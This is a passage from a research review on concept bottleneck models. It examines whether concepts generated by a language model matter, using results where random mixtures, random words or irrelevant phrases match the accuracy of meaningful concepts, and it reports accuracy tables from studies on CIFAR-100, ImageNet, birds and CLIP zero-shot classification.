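Researchers have tested more directly whether meaning helps when the concepts come from a language model, because they can replace a phrase with a random one without annotating any data.

A model built on fixed features can do well with meaningless concepts because its final layer can recover the features from the concept scores and classify from those. Suppose the features are two numbers, a and b, and the "concepts" are the random mixtures 2a + b and a − b. If an image scores 5 and 1, then a must be 2 and b must be 1. In general, this works when there are at least as many independent mixtures as features, as *VLG-CBM* also proves for linear classifiers. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer can suffice, because a network's features tend to vary in fewer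 directions than there are features. On CIFAR-100, several published concept models were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random mixtures.

They then tested whether concept scores kept their meaning, using artificial pictures of single objects defined by shape, colour and texture. They compared two final layers. One learned from the scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 3.

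| Source of the concept labels | Learned final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, with 25% random noise | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, on very different pictures | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 99 | 54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100 | 4 |

The learned layer was almost perfectly accurate even when the scores had lost nearly all their meaning, so task accuracy is not evidence that the scores are meaningful. Random mistakes did little harm because they average out, but the detector's mistakes were systematic.

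*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness as a linearity problem. If one linear layer turns features into concept scores and another turns those scores into classes, the two are equivalent to a single linear layer. On 100 ImageNet classes, such models scored over 85 per cent both with random strings of letters as concepts and with terms from an article on Roman law.

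Tapli and colleagues then put a simple nonlinear step inside the concept detector. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts dropped by about 25 points and varied more between runs. The choice of concepts therefore mattered once the final layer could no longer easily undo the scores. But nonlinearity doesn't rule out leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say their own best models still need checking for it.

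These tests used full training sets, but they also matter for small ones. If a list of concepts lets the model represent every linear classifier on the features, the list doesn't restrict what the model can learn. Any reduction in estimation error must then come from something else, such as LaBo's starting weights or its limits on how phrases combine.

### Random words with many phrases or no images

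*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's phrases about birds with random strings of one to five English words. The random strings did as well as GPT-3's phrases with 512 of each and nearly as well with 256, but their accuracy fell sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings of random words point in nearly unrelated directions, so a long list of them preserves most of the information in an image.

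Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combine random colours with the word "wings". These did better than random words in short lists but worse in long ones, because they all describe similar things. The meaning of the phrases therefore matters when there are few of them. In this comparison, they varied the number of phrases, not the number of training images.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested random text without using any labelled training images. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waffle". An earlier method improves on this by averaging over several descriptions from GPT-3, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". Roth and colleagues replaced these descriptions with random words and characters. The table gives the average accuracy over eight datasets, in per cent.

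| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.6 |
| Random words and characters | 58.6 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of other classes | 55.0 |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 59.0 |

Random text gave the same gain as the descriptions, so most of that gain probably comes from averaging over varied phrases. Meaning still had some effect, since descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy below that of the class name alone. On birds, however, swapping the descriptions made no difference. Broad categories helped by settling ambiguities, such as whether a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete. Combining random text, GPT-3's descriptions and broad categories gave the highest average accuracy, 60.2.

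Every row included the class name, which accounts for most of the accuracy. On birds, CLIP scored 51.3 per cent from the names alone. In the earlier comparison with human-designed concepts, LaBo scored 35.1 per cent with one labelled picture per species and no names in its phrases. Both tests used smaller versions of CLIP, though perhaps not the same one. This strengthens the suspicion that a linear probe starting from class names would do at least as well as LaBo when each class has one labelled image.

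Random words could not have produced that lead in LaBo itself. Without class names, a random phrase assigned to the pelican has no connection to pelicans, so LaBo's starting weights would be useless. LaBo needs phrases that are informative about the class when it has one image per class, but almost any phrases work with many images and a long list. Nobody seems to have tried random words with between one and 16 images per class, the range in which LaBo loses its lead, so the controls do not show how quickly the content of generated concepts stops mattering.
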